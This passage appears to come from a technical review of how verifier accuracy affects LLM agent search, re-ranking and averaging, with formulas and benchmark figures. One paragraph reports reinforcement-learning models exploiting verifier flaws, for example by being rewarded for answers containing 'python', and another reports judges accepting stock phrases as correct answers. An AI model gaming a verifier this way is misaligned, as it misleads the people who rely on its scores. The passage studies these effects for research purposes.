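For agents, the verifier has to judge a long record of actions or the state they leave behind. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks with five recorded runs each. The choice of run could affect the result only on the 36 tasks where some runs passed and others failed.

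- GPT-5.6-luna, scoring the records of the runs, picked a passing run on 24 tasks.
- DeepSeek-V4-flash, scoring them by a different method, picked one on about 28.
- GPT-5.6-luna in Sun and colleagues' own system, which lists the task's requirements and checks them in the finished environment, picked one on 30. This count includes tasks where a passing run only tied for first place.

If only one of five runs passed, a verifier with 90% pairwise accuracy and normally distributed errors would pick it about 74% of the time, or on about 27 of 36 tasks. It would do better where several runs had passed. GPT-5.6-luna's scores for the records therefore look less than 90% accurate, though 36 tasks are too few to be sure. The scores were also close together, with 139 of 180 between 0.45 and 0.55. The verifier programs that Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6-sol wrote for *VerifierBench* averaged about 76% accuracy.

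Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, found a similar weakness in ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sampling more runs raised coverage, but the accuracy of the runs the agents chose consistently fell short of it. Lengthening a single run was not a reliable substitute. Accuracy often stopped rising or fell, partly because agents lost correct answers as their records grew.

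Verifiers can exceed 90% accuracy on narrower questions. In 2024, GPT-4-Turbo ordered 93.8% of the GSM8K pairs correctly. Gupta and Joshi also cite a judge that checked medical answers one criterion at a time, with a false-accept rate of 10.3% and a false-reject rate of 6.8%, for an average accuracy of 91%. The reference verdicts came from a panel of stronger models, so the 91% measures agreement with that panel.

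### Random and systematic errors

Two verifiers with the same accuracy can affect a search very differently. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on a feature of the answer, such as its wording or format. Chen and colleagues simulated only random errors.

Language models make many systematic errors as verifiers. Gupta and Joshi cite 2025 tests in which language-model judges often accepted single symbols or stock opening phrases as correct answers. The average false accept rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, but 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1.

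Suppose a search stays on a dead branch only if the verifier overrates it at three steps in a row. If the verifier has a 10% chance of overrating the branch at each step, independently of the other steps, the search stays there 0.1% of the time. If the error instead comes from something in the opening that every continuation keeps, the verifier repeats it at all three steps, and the search stays there 10% of the time.

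Systematic errors can do less harm than independent errors in iterative correction. If a loop checks ten wrong answers and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, the loop stops on a wrong answer 65% of the time. If the ten answers are near copies and the verifier treats them all alike, that chance stays at 10%.

These are calculations. The closest experiments concern training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and learns to produce those that score well, so it can discover a verifier's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final accuracy on MATH-500 only from 75.9% to 72.0%, although Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30%. In another experiment, the verifier wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

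*Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (2025) reports the same contrast for maths verifiers. Language-model verifiers were much more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed set of answers, but training then exposed patterns that the language models wrongly accepted. Tree search may expose such patterns too, because it also favors whatever scores highest. This is an inference from the training results. It is consistent with the weak results of tree search with GPT-3.5-Turbo, but doesn't prove what caused them.

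### Accuracy on the pairs a search compares

Even purely random errors can do more damage in a search than a test on sampled answers would suggest, because a search often compares candidates that are nearly the same. A model in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (Li, 2026) can be used to estimate the effect. It assumes that quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, that a revised answer's quality has a correlation of 0.9 with the original's, and that the verifier's score is the true quality plus normal noise.

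The chance of ordering two candidates correctly is then

½ + arctan(*q*) / π

where *q* is the typical difference in quality divided by the typical difference in noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of one third, *q* is 3 for two unrelated answers, and the verifier orders 90% of such pairs correctly. For an answer and its revision, *q* falls to 3 × √(1 − 0.9), or 0.95, and accuracy falls to 74%. The verifier is the same in both cases, but small revisions give it less of a difference to detect.

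### What averaging removes

A system can reduce random errors by scoring each candidate several times. If verdicts are 90% accurate and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is right 97.2% of the time and a majority vote of five 99.1%. Averaging *m* numerical scores divides the noise by √*m*. In the example above, raising accuracy on revisions from 74% to 90% takes about 11 scores for each version.

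Averaging repeated votes doesn't remove errors that recur every time. If a verifier always misjudges 5% of answers, no number of votes can raise its accuracy above 95%. Different models also share many errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 study in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. If every pair of judges were equally correlated, that would imply a correlation of about 0.44, and an unlimited panel of such judges would be worth only 2.3 independent votes.

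Li tested averaging in a search where Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeatedly revised a program. The program either packed items into bins or, with Haiku only, planned a tour of 60 cities. At each step, the search scored the old and new versions on the same random batch of 1, 4, 16 or 64 test cases and kept the one with the better score. Li defined true quality as the average over all 200 cases, so the scores contained sampling noise but no systematic error.

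Larger batches led to better programs in six of seven settings. After 150 steps, the tour planner's quality was 0.94 with one case per batch and 1.07 with 64, where 1 is the quality of the starting program. But a batch of 64 needs 64 times as many test runs as a single case. On bin packing, Li's formula for how good the programs would get predicted too much improvement when the model edited the old program and too little when it wrote a new one.

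Storing scores instead of recalculating them introduces another error. A candidate that replaces the current best often has a score that is too high by chance, and the next candidate has to beat that score. In Li's simulation with noise as large as the real variation in quality, the recorded score exceeded the true quality by 2.0 standard deviations after 32 evaluations and by 3.6 after 8,192.

### Other setups, other thresholds

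Li's simulation also compared this kind of search with re-ranking. The table gives the true quality of the returned answer, in standard deviations above the average. The first column shows the noise level as pairwise accuracy on unrelated answers.

| Pairwise accuracy | Evaluations | Re-ranking | Search with new scores | Search with stored scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 32 | 1.45 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
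| 75% | 512 | 2.16 | 1.17 | 2.03 |
| 75% | 32,768 | 2.92 | 1.13 | 4.26 |
| 90% | 32 | 1.96 | 1.39 | 2.06 |
| 90% | 512 | 2.88 | 3.63 | 6.01 |
| 90% | 32,768 | 3.92 | 3.64 | 10.41 |

At 90% accuracy, search with new scores beat re-ranking at a medium budget but not at a small or very large one. Search with stored scores beat re-ranking at all three budgets. With enough evaluations, it did so even at 75% accuracy, although the stored scores were inflated. In the model, small improvements can raise quality without limit, which favors search. In a trial with a real language model, storing scores gave no advantage within 400 evaluations.

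Results with Claude were equally varied. On the tour task, the best of 300 new programs beat search when batches had up to 16 cases, and search led only with 64, by 1.07 to 1.04. Noise therefore seemed to set a threshold on that task, although the figures for search had standard errors of 0.012 to 0.018. No such threshold appeared on bin packing, where search led at every batch size when the prompt asked for an improved or alternative version, and re-ranking led at every size when it asked for a rewrite.

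### Why Chen and colleagues' threshold was near 90%

In Chen and colleagues' search, τ was the verifier's accuracy on complete programs, but each opening took the best score among its completions, which gave a dead one several chances of a lucky score. Suppose a viable opening has one right completion out of five, and a dead one has none. The viable opening misses the top score with probability (1 − τ)τ⁴, and the dead one misses it with probability τ⁵. The formula for pairwise accuracy then gives

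accuracy on openings = [1 + τ⁵ − (1 − τ)τ⁴] / 2

This is 62% at τ = 0.8, 76% at 0.9 and 87% at 0.95, well below the accuracy on complete programs.

A simple model shows what this loss does to the contest with re-ranking. Suppose a problem has five steps, and each step the generator writes is viable with probability *g*. The search writes two options at each step and keeps the higher-scoring one. If *a* is its accuracy on openings, it solves the problem with probability

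[*g*² + 2*g*(1 − *g*)*a*]⁵

Re-ranking samples two complete answers, each correct with probability *p* = *g*⁵, and succeeds with probability *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)τ. The verifier accuracy τ at which search overtakes re-ranking depends heavily on the generator.

| Chance that a complete answer is right | Search overtakes re-ranking at a τ of about |
|---|---|
| 30% | 86% |
| 60% | 92% |
| 90% | 98% |

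CodeLlama's greedy answers solved between 16% and 62% of the problems in the simulation, so this model predicts that search overtakes re-ranking at roughly 90% verifier accuracy. The match is only approximate because the real search sampled more candidates and could return to earlier openings. The model also leaves out the compute needed to generate the completions. If the verifier judged openings as accurately as complete answers, search would beat re-ranking at any accuracy above 50%.

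Several other factors move the threshold:

- *Path length.* More steps matter mainly when each one adds risk. Spreading the same 60% solve rate over 20 steps instead of five moves the crossing only from 92% to 91%, because each step is then easier. But in a search that discards every partial answer below a fixed score, each extra check is another chance to lose a viable path.
- *Number of solutions.* A search can afford more mistakes when several paths lead to a right answer. Sudoku and 3-SAT puzzles, which can have several solutions, were among the tasks with the largest gains in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. GSM8K and AIME problems were too, though each has a single answer, so ease of checking may matter more.
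- *Backtracking.* The ability to return to earlier steps lowers the accuracy a search needs, provided that later scores reveal the mistake.
- *The dominant error.* As with the *VerifierBench* programs, a strict verifier suits re-ranking, and a lenient one may suit a search that has a reliable final check. With a generator that is right 30% of the time, 93% of the answers that AceMath-7B-RM accepts would be right, compared with 52% for the unnamed MATH-500 verifier. If the same rates held for partial answers, a viable path would survive three checks 22% of the time with AceMath and 59% with the other.
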